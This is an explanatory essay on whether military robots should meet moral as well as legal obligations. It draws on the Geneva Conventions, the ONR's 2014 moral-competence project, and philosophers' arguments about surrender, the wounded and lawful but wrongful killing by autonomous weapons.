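# Should Military Robots Meet Moral as Well as Legal Obligations in Combat?

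## What would it mean for a military robot to meet moral duties as well as legal ones?

A military robot is any uncrewed machine that an armed force uses, whether it carries weapons, cargo or patients. Some wait for a person's command at every step, while others work alone for long stretches. The more a robot does alone, the more often it will face situations in which a human soldier would have to ask what is right. Almost everyone who writes on the subject accepts that armed forces must use such machines within the law of war (also called international humanitarian law), the treaties and customary rules that govern conduct in armed conflict. They disagree about whether following the law is enough. Some researchers want engineers to build robots that also meet moral duties, including duties that go further than any treaty, such as breaking off a delivery to help a wounded soldier or sparing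 an enemy who is helpless but still a lawful target.

### Armed and unarmed machines

Most public argument concerns autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. This definition is close to the US Department of Defense's wording, and Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, trace much the same idea through the work of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Human Rights Watch and many scholars. The definition is broad enough to include landmines and the missile interceptors that armies have fielded for decades. It excludes a remotely operated drone whose pilot makes every targeting decision, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), and a weapon can be autonomous without any artificial intelligence. These weapons differ from others in that the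 person who activates one may not know exactly what it will strike, or when, or where.

Some definitions of "autonomous" are narrower. The British Ministry of Defence once reserved the word for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and could then state that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood reject such definitions, partly because some of them call the weapon an "agent". On their view, an agent can take responsibility for its choices, so requiring agency would turn the whole subject into science fiction. Most of the debate uses the broad sense, in which "autonomous" means only that the machine acts without a person's input at the time, not that it has a will of its own.

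Lundgren and Wood also define autonomous systems in general, as machines that can pursue a goal set by a human deployer without human input along the way, and they include machines used for logistics and other support work. A supply robot of this kind picks no targets, but it can still leave someone to die. In Patrick Tucker's Defense One article *Now The Military Is Going To Build Robots That Have Morals*, Paul Bello, who directed the cognitive science programme at the US Office of Naval Research, said that unarmed systems "may still be forced to make moral decisions". He gave the example of a robot doing triage in a disaster, which has to choose whom to evacuate or treat first. Route Fifty's *Can we delegate moral decisions to robots?* (2014) describes an army robot that comes across a wounded soldier while taking medicine to a field hospital. The rules on attacks don't help this robot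 choose what to do, because it isn't attacking anyone.

In 2014 there was another reason to begin with unarmed machines. Smithsonian magazine's *Can Killer Robots Learn to Follow the Rules of War?* predicted that robots outside human control would stay in non-combat roles such as surveillance, rescue and medical care for the foreseeable future. That forecast looks much weaker now. By November 2026, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the campaign Stop Killer Robots were citing growing reports that militaries were already testing and deploying autonomous weapons (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026).

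### What the law asks, and of whom

The legal rule of *distinction* allows parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. *Proportionality* forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive for the military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The law also forbids attacking a fighter who is *hors de combat* (French for "out of the fight") because he has been captured, has surrendered, or is defenceless from wounds or sickness. *Rules of engagement* are a military's own orders on when and how its members may use force, and they are often stricter than the law. For example, a commander may forbid her troops to fire on a building that the law would let them attack.

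The *Rolling text* (2025), a December negotiating draft from the United Nations' Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), says that states, parties to a conflict and individuals have obligations under the law of war, and machines have none. A robot, like a rifle, cannot commit a war crime. So to say that a robot "meets its legal duties" means that its behaviour allows the people who deploy it to meet theirs.

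Much the same shorthand works for moral duties. One can ask whether a robot does what a decent soldier would do in its place without first settling whether it could have duties of its own. In the same draft, the experts wanted a human to assess the legal obligations and also wanted "due regard for ethical considerations". They listed ethics separately from law and assigned both to the human chain of command.

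### Where law and morality part

Moral and legal duties often require the same thing. Suppose a soldier finds an enemy rifleman who has been shot in both legs and has thrown his weapon away. He is *hors de combat*, so both the law and ordinary decency forbid her to shoot him. A robot that followed the law in this case would do the right thing without needing any further moral capacity.

Suppose that two armies have signed a ceasefire that begins at noon. At ten to twelve, a gun crew shells an enemy barracks, knowing that the ceasefire will hold and that the strike will gain nothing. The soldiers inside are combatants, and until noon the rule of distinction leaves them open to attack. Some lawyers would answer that a strike with no military purpose is already unlawful, and the case does depend on how broadly one applies the idea of military necessity. But on the common reading, combatants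 are lawful targets until the fighting stops, so the crew has acted lawfully and still wasted lives. A robot that had the same orders and always obeyed the law would have fired too.

In the third case, by contrast, a soldier crosses open ground under fire to drag a wounded enemy into cover. Her act is good, but the law does not require it. Although armies are legally obliged to collect and care for the wounded as far as they are able, nobody would put her on trial for staying in cover.

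This last case changes when the rescuer is a machine. People excuse the soldier who stays put mainly because the run might kill her, whereas a robot risks its hardware and whatever it is carrying. We can't determine from the human example whether a rescue that would be heroic for a person is a duty for those who build and send the robot, or a foolish way to lose the only vehicle that can reach a field hospital.

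These cases involve two kinds of duty. Restraint toward the man with wounded legs and toward the soldiers in the barracks fulfills a duty not to harm, while the run across open ground fulfills a duty to aid. The difference matters greatly to an engineer because a robot can comply with nearly every prohibition on harm by standing still, and a designer who is unsure of the machine's judgment can make that the default. There is no such default for aid, since the robot must detect that a person needs help, work out what would help, and compare that need with the task it is already doing.

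Duties of aid also conflict with one another more easily than duties not to harm. A robot can refrain from shooting a thousand prisoners at once, but with a single stretcher it can carry only one casualty at a time. Roboticists call it a norm conflict when a system cannot satisfy all the rules or duties it has been given, and a robot with duties of aid will face such conflicts routinely.

### Wallach's three levels

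Wendell Wallach, a Yale scholar of machine ethics, proposed a scale of machine morality that many later writers borrow. He told Yale Scientific that technologies vary in their autonomy, meaning what they have the power to do, and in their ethical sensitivity, meaning the range of inputs they can use in deciding. A hammer has neither, while a thermostat has a little of both because it senses temperature and can turn on a furnace. Wallach distinguishes three levels as autonomy and ethical sensitivity rise together.

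At the level of *operational morality*, designers can foresee the situations the machine will meet and program a response to each, so they do all the moral reasoning themselves. Wallach's example is a robot that cares for the elderly. Its designers know that a patient may refuse medicine, so they decide beforehand what the robot will do. A military equivalent would be a cargo vehicle that brakes whenever a person stands in its path.

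*Functional morality* begins when a machine faces a situation no one foresaw and must judge between courses of action that no one has ranked for it. In *Moral Machines*, Wallach and Allen (2009) describe moral agents as regulating their behaviour in light of "the harms their actions may cause or the duties they may neglect", and they hold that a machine could do this without consciousness. Their description covers both the duty not to harm and the duty to help.

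*Full moral agency* is the level of a normal adult human, who acts for moral reasons and can deserve praise or blame. Wallach thought machines were far from this. He also thought that the most advanced machines of the day had only operational morality, but that judgment is now out of date. He made it when driverless cars were first on trial in Nevada, and today's language models respond to requests that no designer listed in advance. This does not show that they respond well or that anything could make them blameworthy.

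Supporters of moral robots are asking for the middle level. They say that a robot medic will meet situations its programmers did not foresee and should have some means of handling them decently. They do not say that it must feel pity or deserve praise. Selmer Bringsjord, a logician at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI), gives the reason in RPI's *Rensselaer Professors Part of Team Funded To Teach Robots Right From Wrong* (2014), where he says that no finite set of rules written in advance can cover every scenario in war.

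Wallach's levels describe how a machine arrives at its behaviour, so they do not correspond to the choice between legal and moral standards. A robot that its makers hold strictly to the law may still need functional morality, because nobody can write out every judgment of proportionality in advance. And a very simple robot can serve a duty that goes beyond the law if its programmers make it stop and radio for a medic whenever its camera picks up a person lying still.

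Before a system can weigh anything, it has to recognize that it is in a morally significant situation. Wallach calls this difficulty the "frames problem". For example, a supply robot might class a casualty as an obstacle and steer around him without ever starting to reason morally. Better rules about when to help would make no difference in that case, though better perception might.

### The Navy's project of 2014

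The Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the US Navy, had been interested in these questions for some years. It funded *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Abney and Bekey, 2008), a report with a chapter on programming morality that opened with the step from operational to functional morality. In May 2014 the Office announced a grant of $7.5 million over five years to researchers at Tufts, Brown, RPI, Yale and Georgetown. Bello, the responsible programme officer, explained the timing to Tucker by pointing to Google's driverless cars, which were legal and in use in several states while researchers were still catching up on the ethics and the law. He did not want the military "caught similarly flat-footed" where lives were at stake.

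Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist who directs the Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory at Tufts, led the project. Bertram Malle worked on it at Brown, and Bringsjord, Naveen Govindarajulu and Mei Si at RPI, with John Mikhail of Georgetown and Joshua Knobe of Yale as consultants. (Wallach commented on the grant in the press, but RPI's list of the team does not include him.)

Scheutz chose *moral competence* as a goal that engineers could work toward. He defined it roughly as the ability to learn, reason with, act on and talk about "the laws and societal conventions on which humans tend to agree." The definition leaves out feelings and free will, so a machine could be morally competent and still fall well short of full moral agency. The definition also includes laws, and the project never set morality against the law of war but treated legal rules as one part of what a competent robot has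 to handle.

The definition's weakness is its reliance on agreement. Where people disagree, as they do over the ceasefire case, it doesn't specify what the robot should be competent in. Conventions can also be bad. A robot that had mastered the customs of an army that shoots its prisoners would score well on all four abilities. Scheutz offered the definition as a rough one, and it works as a research goal, but someone still has to decide whose norms the robot learns.

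The project page of the Tufts HRI Lab describes an ambitious plan. The researchers would first establish what human moral competence consists of: how people represent norms, what minimal vocabulary they need to discuss them, and which mental processes lie behind their moral judgments. They would then turn the findings into formal logic and a working robot architecture, in which a fast check flags ethically charged situations and slower reasoning takes over when the check is not enough. The robot would also justify its decisions to people in English. The team also planned to study how humans react to robots and when they grant or deny them moral agency. The project would end with demanding demonstrations of robots acting ethically when conditions change and goals conflict.

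The first planned demonstration was more modest. At a conference in Chicago that May, the RPI group intended to show two robots, one that gives in to the temptation of revenge and one whose moral logic restrains it. Resisting revenge is a duty not to harm, which a robot could meet by standing still, so it is much easier than knowing when to abandon a delivery.

Bello told Tucker that the systems he had in mind were much more broadly useful in first response, search and rescue, and medicine, but that he could not take robots in a theatre of war "completely off the table". Much of the later argument was about that second remark.

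### Three positions

Scheutz and Malle (2014) argue in *Think and Do the Right Thing* that robots which live among people will inevitably face morally charged situations, including true dilemmas, so designers should build explicit mechanisms for moral competence into their architectures. The premise is hard to dispute. A supply robot will pass wounded soldiers whether or not anyone planned for it, and designers who ignore this have in effect decided that it will drive on. But that a robot will face a moral choice does not show that it should make the choice itself, if it can call a human who will. The argument is strongest where the radio link is dead or the casualty has only minutes. Wallach mentions a bolder hope, that robots may choose better than people because they may consider more courses of action.

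A second group favours a law-based constraint, which holds a robot to the law of war and the rules of engagement but to no further moral standard. The roboticist Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech did most to show how this might work in a machine. His design includes an "ethical governor", a software component that blocks any lethal action not permitted by encoded legal rules and orders. Tucker quotes a 2007 paper in which Arkin said he was convinced that unmanned systems "can perform more ethically than human soldiers are capable of". The argument is that robots can follow rules of engagement to the letter and do not panic or shoot in anger. "Ethically" here largely means "within the rules", and Arkin is comparing robots with real soldiers, who break them, so a robot could count as more ethical without ever having helped anyone. Those who favour a legal standard do not find this a serious objection,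 because states have already agreed on the law but not on a code of battlefield kindness.

Others would not let machines make such decisions. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, who debated Arkin before the United Nations in Geneva in the same month as the grant, told Tucker that to be moral, one has to understand others and know what it means to suffer. He said a robot with rules of ethics installed "won't really care" and will only carry out its designer's idea of ethics. Strictly applied, this argument means that a medical robot cannot be moral any more than an armed one can. Yet Sharkey called the example of scheduling help for wounded soldiers "a good one", and said he would be troubled if such a system were extended to weapons that decide to kill. His position therefore includes two claims. The first is that no machine can meet a moral duty, and the second, which does not depend on the first,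 is that no machine should decide to take a life.

Current campaigns argue for the second claim. In November 2026 Human Rights Watch and its partners called for a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. A few months earlier, the ICRC (2026) had proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that militaries design or use to target humans directly. The states that met in Geneva that November gave their experts two more years to draft an instrument but left open whether it would be legally binding, as reported in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). These proposals all concern weapons, and none of them covers whether the robot with the medicine should stop.

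## What does the law of war already require toward wounded, surrendering and distressed soldiers?

The talks in Geneva concern weapons, but older treaties cover the treatment of wounded soldiers. Governments adopted the *Geneva Convention for the Amelioration of the Condition of the Wounded* (1949), usually known as the First Geneva Convention, for soldiers on land, and a Second Convention for those at sea. Additional Protocol I of 1977 supplements them. These texts already contain much of what people ask of a humane robot, so an army whose robots help enemy casualties is often only meeting an obligation its government accepted decades ago.

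### The duty to search, collect and care

Article 12 of the First Convention forbids anyone to kill, torture or otherwise harm the wounded and sick. The party that has a casualty in its power, whether its own or the enemy's, must also care for him regardless of nationality, religion or politics, and may not wilfully leave him "without medical assistance and care". Under the same article, only urgent medical reasons may decide the order of treatment. If a medical robot reaches two casualties and the enemy soldier has the more urgent wound, it must treat him first. Programming the robot to treat its own side first regardless of urgency would lead to a breach of the Convention.

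Article 15 requires the parties to a conflict, at all times and particularly after an engagement, to "take all possible measures to search for and collect the wounded and sick" without delay. They must also protect the wounded from pillage, see that they get adequate care, and search for the dead. In its online casebook, the ICRC treats part of this as a duty of due diligence, under which a party must prevent harm to the wounded from other people and from natural causes, such as freezing temperatures.

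For civil wars and other conflicts inside one country, Article 3 sets a minimum that binds every party, including rebels. It requires them to collect and care for the wounded and sick, and does not limit this duty to what is possible. The same article in the Second Convention, the *Geneva Convention for the amelioration of wounded sick and shipwrecked members* (1949), adds the shipwrecked. In wars between states, the Second Convention covers only forces on board ship, and troops come under the First as soon as they land. The duty to search is also narrower at sea, where, according to the ICRC's casebook, it arises only after each engagement. A navy that sends out an uncrewed patrol boat therefore has less searching to do under the Convention than an army with a cargo vehicle. However, *The updated ICRC Commentary on the Second Geneva Convention* (2016) places the Convention alongside other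 treaties that protect people in distress at sea.

The First Geneva Convention distinguishes obligation from kindness. It requires armies to help wounded soldiers, but civilians are only required not to harm them. Under Article 18, military authorities may appeal to the "charity" of local people to collect and nurse the wounded.

The law already covers some of the behaviour that researchers have wanted to demonstrate in robots. For example, the RPI group's demonstration was about resisting revenge. Article 46 forbids all reprisals against wounded soldiers, so in that case the robot would need no morality beyond the Convention.

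### Who must act, and how much is "possible"

The Convention places these duties on the "Parties to the conflict". Article 45 requires each party, acting through its commanders-in-chief, to see to the details of carrying them out and to provide for "unforeseen cases" in line with the Convention's general principles. States must prosecute people who commit or order grave breaches, and no state may absolve itself of liability for them. None of these provisions gives a machine a duty. If a robot comes across a casualty in a situation its makers did not foresee, the commanders are responsible for providing for that case.

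Enforcement is much stronger for harm than for neglect. Grave breaches include wilful killing and wilfully causing great suffering, but not failing to search for the wounded. States must still suppress lesser violations, but a commander whose supply robots drive past casualties faces far less legal risk than one who orders the robots to run them over.

The duty to search belongs to the party as a whole, so the Convention does not require any particular vehicle to stop. If a supply robot radios a casualty's position and an ambulance reaches him in time, the army has done its duty even if the robot drives on. But if only the robot can reach him before he dies, and its load can wait, driving past probably does not count as taking all possible measures. An army that drives dozens of cameras across a battlefield without software to flag a body on the ground is also arguably not searching as hard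 as it could.

Neither "possible" nor "feasible", the word in the ICRC's casebook, settles whether a commander must search if doing so would lose her a vehicle, an hour or the element of surprise. An army that has to abandon wounded men to the enemy must leave medical staff and supplies with them "as far as military considerations permit", and the parties must arrange truces to remove the wounded "whenever circumstances permit". The sentence about searching has no such exception, which suggests that its drafters meant it to be stricter, although it can hardly require sending stretcher-bearers into machine-gun fire.

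Here a robot changes the legal position as well as the moral one. A rescue under fire that an army could not reasonably demand of a medic may become one of its "possible measures" once it owns a machine that can make the trip. On this reading, an army's legal duties grow as its equipment improves, even if the treaty is not amended. A commander can reply that the machine is also her only means of supplying a platoon that will otherwise run out of ammunition, and the treaty's text does not rule out that argument.

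### Ambulances and ammunition carriers

A robot's own protection from attack depends on the work it does. Article 35 gives vehicles that carry the wounded or medical equipment the same protection as mobile medical units, which the enemy may not attack. They lose it only if someone uses them, outside their humanitarian duties, for "acts harmful to the enemy", and only after the enemy has given a warning that is ignored. An enemy who captures such a vehicle must care for the wounded inside. The robot that finds a casualty while taking medicine to a field hospital is therefore protected.

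A robot that carries shells to a gun battery has no such protection, and the enemy may destroy it. If it picks up a wounded man on the way, attacking him would still be illegal, but he would be riding on a lawful target. His side could argue that the robot has become a transport of the wounded, since Article 35, unlike the rules on medical aircraft and permanent medical staff, does not require it to do only medical work. That argument is weak while the shells are still on board. Marking the robot with a red cross would not help, because the Convention reserves the emblem for medical units, staff and equipment. So a program that sent every passing robot to the nearest casualty could put him in more danger than one that called an ambulance and left him where he was.

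Some of the other medical rules are awkward to apply to robots. The staff of a medical unit may carry weapons to defend themselves and their patients, but the article refers to armed *personnel*, and it is unclear whether it covers a gun that a robot ambulance fires by itself. A robot ambulance out of radio contact can receive and act on a warning only if its makers have equipped it to. The 1949 text is stricter about medical aircraft. It protects them only when they fly at heights, at times and on routes that both sides have agreed on, and it requires them to obey every summons to land. An evacuation drone that chose its own route to avoid bad weather could lose that protection.

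### Who is out of the fight

The wounded man's immunity from attack is part of a wider rule protecting fighters who are *hors de combat* (out of the fight). Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note from a British non-profit, says the rule also covers people who are defenceless because they are unconscious or shipwrecked. It protects soldiers who want to surrender, but only after they have clearly expressed that intention. Attackers must do "everything feasible" to verify that their targets are not *hors de combat*.

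The philosopher Robert Sparrow sets out the main legal texts on surrender in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015). Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on a person whom the attacker recognises as *hors de combat* (out of the fight), or who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as such. A surrendering soldier has this protection only while he abstains from hostile acts and does not try to escape. Customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a given treaty, also forbids such attacks. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid ordering troops to give no quarter, meaning to take no prisoners, and the Protocol forbids fighting on that basis.

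The words "should be recognized" matter for machines because a party cannot excuse an attack on a man with his hands up merely by showing that nobody noticed him. If a human gunner would have seen him, the camera's failure to detect him is a poor defence, since a commander chose to send the camera. But the article doesn't specify whether to judge recognition by what a human would have seen or by what the machine could detect.

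Article 42 of the Protocol also protects people parachuting from an aircraft in distress. "Distress" here describes the aircraft, and no comparable rule protects a soldier on the ground just because he is terrified.

### Recognising surrender by sensor

All of these prohibitions depend on a person or machine recognising who is protected. Sparrow, who addresses the ethics of the problem and leaves its legality to lawyers, assumes that autonomous weapons will accurately distinguish military from civilian objects in at least some settings. A weapon might even identify enemy soldiers by looking for a human-sized heat signature within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. That would locate a soldier, but to detect surrender the weapon must also work out whether he has dropped the rifle, left cover and raised his hands.

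The signs of surrender vary between countries and between kinds of unit, so recognising a surrender takes more than recognising gestures. For Sparrow, it means recognising several intentions at once. The soldier must intend to stop fighting and put himself in the enemy's hands, to have the enemy see this, and to make it so plain that failing to see it would be negligent. When those conditions hold, the signal itself immediately ends his status as a lawful target, much as saying "I promise" makes a promise.

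Soldiers sometimes pretend to surrender to gain an advantage. This is *perfidy*, a serious violation in itself, and an attacker who has good reason to think a surrender is false may keep firing. If a weapon treated every white flag as genuine, the enemy could easily defeat it by raising one whenever it approached and resuming the fight when it left. But if one false surrender made the weapon less likely to accept the next, it might kill soldiers who were genuinely surrendering. Human troops make these mistakes too, but they have a lifetime's practice in judging other people's intentions.

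Sparrow offers three standards for how reliably a robot must recognize surrender and does not choose between them. The first requires it to match what soldiers actually achieve in the field, including the careless ones. A stricter standard requires it to match soldiers who make every reasonable effort to check. The strictest requires near-perfect accuracy, on the ground that a person who has surrendered has a right not to be attacked at all and that there is no obvious limit to how well a machine could perform. The choice depends on what the rule is for. If it is meant to reduce deaths, a robot that does slightly better than real soldiers is an improvement. If each surrendering soldier has a claim against whoever is about to shoot him, he can fairly object to getting less care because his enemy sent a robot. The phrase "should be recognized" in Article 41 fits the middle standard best, since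 it refers to what an attacker ought to have noticed rather than what attackers usually notice.

He considers several ways round the problem:

- A human could approve every attack. This works only while there is a radio link and enough time, and a weapon used this way is no longer autonomous in the usual sense.
- The weapon could fire only at other machines, or only at troops who are themselves firing. Both limits protect people who have surrendered, but they give up much of the weapon's military value.
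- Soldiers could carry electronic surrender beacons. Regular navies and tank units might adopt them, but insurgents probably would not, and a soldier who lost his beacon could not surrender to a machine that recognised nothing else.
- Armies could keep such weapons to settings where surrender is easy to read or hardly arises. A tank crew that gives up typically reverses the turret, opens the hatches and stands on or beside the vehicle, and a surrendering submarine may surface and fly a white flag.

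Sparrow thinks the last of these is the most promising, though it would still rule out much of warfare. It helps least when infantry fight in towns or jungle, where the difficult surrenders happen.

Sparrow's most useful distinction is between a weapon on a "tight leash" and one on a "long leash". A heavy torpedo may run for thirty or forty minutes, and its target could surrender in that time. Hitting the ship after it surrendered would be a tragedy but not a war crime, provided that the person who fired had checked beforehand. By contrast, a navy might release an uncrewed submarine to attack any warship it meets across a wide area over several months. No person has looked at the particular ship it finds. Whoever launched it may have estimated that the chance of hitting a surrendered crew was small, but Sparrow doubts that such an estimate counts as taking reasonable precautions toward the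 crew it does hit. The launch might also come close to denying quarter, if the rule against doing so requires a force to keep surrender possible and not just to refrain from forbidding it. Sparrow says he remains undecided.

A machine that recognises surrender may still be unable to accept it. Sparrow allows that a surrendering soldier may, after a reasonable time, pick up his rifle and rejoin the war if no troops are near enough to take him prisoner. Armies that saw this happen might treat every surrender to a robot as a trick, which Sparrow thinks would be disastrous. He rejects as an excuse the view, held by some, that soldiers can surrender only if there is a unit able to take control of them. Under that view, a robot would not have to recognise surrender, but surrendering to it would be impossible.

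A soldier who raises his hands to a remotely piloted drone is surrendering to the pilot, who can hold fire, guide him toward captors and judge whether he means it. Even a successful surrender of this kind is evidence about the pilot and the camera, and we learn almost nothing from it about whether software could make the same judgment alone. The same is true when a remote driver brings back a casualty on a robot stretcher.

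### Recognising a wound

A wounded man may give no signal at all. Someone who lies still could be unconscious, dead, asleep or waiting to shoot.

The campaigning article *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* argued in May 2013 that sensors might detect a human but "cannot tell us much else", and that robots could not reliably distinguish wounded or surrendering fighters from dangerous ones. Both this assessment and Sparrow's of machine vision are old, and the technology changes fast, so neither is a safe guide to what a camera can detect today. Their point about context has held up better. The article's example is the Israeli Harpy, a loitering weapon that homes in on radar signals that are not on its list of friendly ones. It cannot determine whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft site or the roof of a school.

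Others are more hopeful. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) reports the objection that autonomous weapons miss the subtle cues of surrender and incapacity, yet regards these weapons as a step toward less brutal warfare. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* points out that some protected targets are easy to identify, such as a building or vehicle with a large red cross on its roof. A wounded rifleman has no such marking, and the article accepts that recognising him is a separate problem. It proposes that states agree on detailed specifications for recognising fighters who are *hors de combat* and test weapons against those specifications in realistic conditions. This is sensible, though surrender would be much easier to recognise in a test with actors who know how to surrender than in combat.

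The harm an error does also depends on the robot's job. An armed robot that mistakes a wounded man for a threat kills him, while a supply robot that mistakes a sleeping man for a casualty only makes an unnecessary radio call. A detector may therefore be reliable enough to decide when to call a medic even if it is far too unreliable to decide whom to shoot.

### Where the rules run out

A young conscript who has lost his rifle and is crouching in a trench, too frightened to move, is not *hors de combat* by the usual criteria, so an attacker may lawfully kill him. He is not in the enemy's power, is not wounded and has not signalled surrender. He remains a lawful target if he runs. A soldier who merely stops shooting in the hope that nobody will notice him has not surrendered either, though Sparrow regards this as entirely legitimate conduct.

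One argument for protecting him is that Article 3 covers members of armed forces who have "laid down their arms", though losing a rifle in a panic is not obviously the same as laying it down. Another is that he might count as sick if fear has left him unable to act, since the First Convention does not define sickness. A programmer can't derive a clear instruction from either argument. A human soldier who sees the boy can decide not to fire, but the law also allows her to fire. Whether firing can still be wrong is a moral question.

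The law also does not establish which of two duties comes first. Its rule on medical urgency sets the order in which waiting patients are treated. It does not determine whether the robot should help a casualty on the road or deliver the medicine it is carrying to the men who need it at the field hospital, and it does not clearly cover whom to collect first. An engineer could choose to extend the medical rule to both cases, but the treaty does not require it.

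The articles also don't specify how much risk an army must accept to save a life. The people in charge must decide what chance of losing the vehicle is acceptable and how long a delivery may wait. A robot needs a threshold for such decisions before it sets out, even if it is only an instruction to call a human, so someone has to turn "all possible measures" into a setting.

### The Martens Clause

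Article 63 of the First Convention seems to offer a way to fill these gaps with morality. It allows a state to withdraw from the treaty, but adds that the parties to a conflict remain bound by the principles of the law of nations, which result from established usages, from "the laws of humanity" and from "the dictates of the public conscience". Lawyers call this wording the Martens Clause, and they disagree about whether it can turn a widely held moral view into a legal limit.

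On a broad reading of the article, public conscience can make law. The article names it alongside established usage, which plainly can make law, so conscience should be able to as well. On this reading, if most people were appalled by machines that shoot terrified conscripts or drive past the dying, their revulsion would have legal weight even where no treaty mentions robots.

On a narrow reading, the clause only prevents a gap in the law, so that a state that leaves the Convention is still not free to massacre the wounded. It says that parties *remain* bound, which suggests that the obligations already exist. Public conscience would then help explain where the principles behind those obligations came from, but would not add a new principle each time opinion shifts. The clause appears in an article about withdrawal, which supports this reading, at least for the First Convention.

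Even the broad reading would give engineers little guidance. The public may well condemn abandoning a casualty, but it is unlikely to have a view on whether forty minutes is too long to delay a delivery of blood. Article 45, on unforeseen cases, is more useful in practice because care for the wounded is plainly one of the Convention's general principles. On that basis, an army could already order its supply robots to stop for casualties, without waiting for lawyers to agree on what public conscience requires.

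## Why might an attack that is lawful still be wrong for a machine to carry out?

If a robot shot the terrified conscript in the trench, its commander would probably have broken no law. Some lawful attacks, like the shelling of the barracks ten minutes before the ceasefire, are wrong whoever makes them. Several philosophers argue more narrowly that a killing people might accept, or at least forgive, from a soldier can be wrong when an autonomous weapon does it.

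These philosophers disagree about why a lawful attack might be wrong for a machine to carry out, and their reasons support different remedies. Some would have engineers program restraint into the weapon, some would keep it from targeting people, and others want a treaty ban.

### The soldier's excuse

The philosopher Linda Eggert (2022), in *Handle With Care*, warns against asking only whether autonomous weapons can obey the law of war. Even perfect obedience, she argues, is compatible with "morally wrongful killing on a massive scale". Her argument runs as follows:

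1. The law permits some killing that is morally wrong. Soldiers in an unjust war may kill the people defending against them, and may kill civilians as a side effect if the harm is not excessive.
2. The law has good reason to permit this, because human soldiers often act under duress, in confusion, or in the false belief that their cause is just.
3. A robot is never frightened, coerced or deceived in the way that excuses a person.
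4. So the permission should not extend to killing by robots.

Eggert was writing in the first year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The invading soldiers had the same legal right to use force as the Ukrainians, even where it killed civilians, as long as they followed the rules of distinction and proportionality. She calls this morally absurd, since no harm is proportionate to an unjust goal. But some of those soldiers believed they were going to free Ukrainians from fascists, and she thinks it would be unfair to demand that deceived people let themselves die rather than shoot back. This argument for letting soldiers shoot back doesn't extend to robots, because nobody owes a robot that kind of consideration.

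One objection is that the permission to attack belongs to the officer who sends the robot, not to the robot itself, and that she may be as badly deceived as any rifleman. Eggert anticipates this and answers that a law fit for human conduct need not be fit for what she calls "autonomized conduct". That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the officer should lose her excuse when she chooses a different weapon.

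The second premise is also incomplete. The law treats both sides alike partly because nobody can be certain whose cause is just, and partly because holding soldiers responsible for the justice of their war might destabilise a fragile system of rules. Eggert grants both reasons and sets them aside, yet both apply to a war fought with robots. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins point out that no international body can rule definitively on which side is just and enforce its ruling. If only the just side's robots were allowed to kill, every government would claim that its own side was just.

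But uncertainty can also support Eggert's argument. A soldier who can't tell whether the man in front of her has done anything to make himself a fair target may have to shoot anyway, because if she waits he may kill her. When a robot waits, its owners often risk only the robot. People deserve some leniency for acting on poor information when they can't safely get better information, and a commander who could have done so deserves less. This saves part of the argument, but only for cases in which the machine can safely hold its fire. The argument then depends on the danger on the ground and no longer on the justice of the war.

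Eggert's argument also depends on the standards for machines being at least as strict as those for people. *Getting machines to do your dirty work* (2025) disputes this, arguing that people may sometimes program a machine to do what it would be wrong for a human to do, in part because they can know beforehand how the machine will behave. In *Autonomised harming* (2023), Eggert discusses the similar possibility, which she calls peculiar, that handing an otherwise impermissible harmful act to a machine might make it permissible.

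If Eggert's argument works, it gives little support to building moral judgment into weapons. A robot would have to work out which individuals had lost their right not to be killed, which depends on whose war was just. Soldiers and lawyers can't reliably do this either. Eggert considers a separate body of law under which autonomous weapons could harm only people who are overwhelmingly likely to be morally liable to it, but finds it hopelessly impractical. She would prefer to give human rights a larger role throughout the law of war. Until that happens, she suggests limiting autonomous weapons to attacks on property or to non-lethal force, such as sound waves and non-blinding lasers.

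These are restrictions, and she takes no final position on a ban, though she says the case against deployment becomes more urgent if machines can't meet the stricter standard. A rule limiting machines to attacking property would protect fewer people than it appears to, because a tank, for example, can have a crew inside.

### When wounding would be enough

In *The Problem with Killer Robots*, Nathan Wood grants most of what advocates of autonomous weapons claim, including that robots aim better than people, take in information faster, feel no fear, and can move closer to check a target because nobody dies if the enemy destroys them. He then asks why a machine this capable would need to kill. An army wins battles by inflicting casualties, but in military usage a casualty is anyone who can no longer fight, alive or dead. The robot could aim for the legs, or get near enough to take the rifle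 away. If it can win without killing, then killing is unnecessary and therefore wrong.

Unlike the robot, a soldier facing the same enemy has her own life to protect, and no one can reasonably expect her to walk toward a gunman for a better look. So shooting him in the chest may be necessary for her but not for the robot. Wood cites the weapons engineer John Canning's "dream machine", which would pull the rifle from an enemy's hands, saw it in half and give him back the pieces.

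Wood thinks many such killings would also be illegal. Additional Protocol I forbids weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding bullets, rests on the idea that an army needs only to disable enemy soldiers. Both rules govern weapons, so a rifleman may still aim at the chest. But on Wood's reading they forbid a government to design a machine that makes death certain if one that disables would work equally well. If he is right, some of these attacks are unlawful, so they are not cases where law and morality differ. On the more common reading, under which the barracks could lawfully be attacked until noon, they remain lawful, and Wood's objection is a moral one.

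A machine has no life of its own to protect, but the force it belongs to often does. Suppose a robot is guarding the road into a village where a platoon is asleep, and a man approaches with a rocket launcher. If the robot aims at his knees and misses, the platoon could be killed. Sometimes the knees are hidden, as when a rifleman fires from a trench, and a man with a shattered leg can still use a radio. Wood accepts that if lethal machines do fight better, the principle of necessity does not rule them out. He puts the burden of proof on governments, because the Protocol requires them to check the legality of new weapons before adopting them. That seems fair, but he has no evidence of his own that a robot built to wound would be as effective, and infers it from the advocates' optimism.

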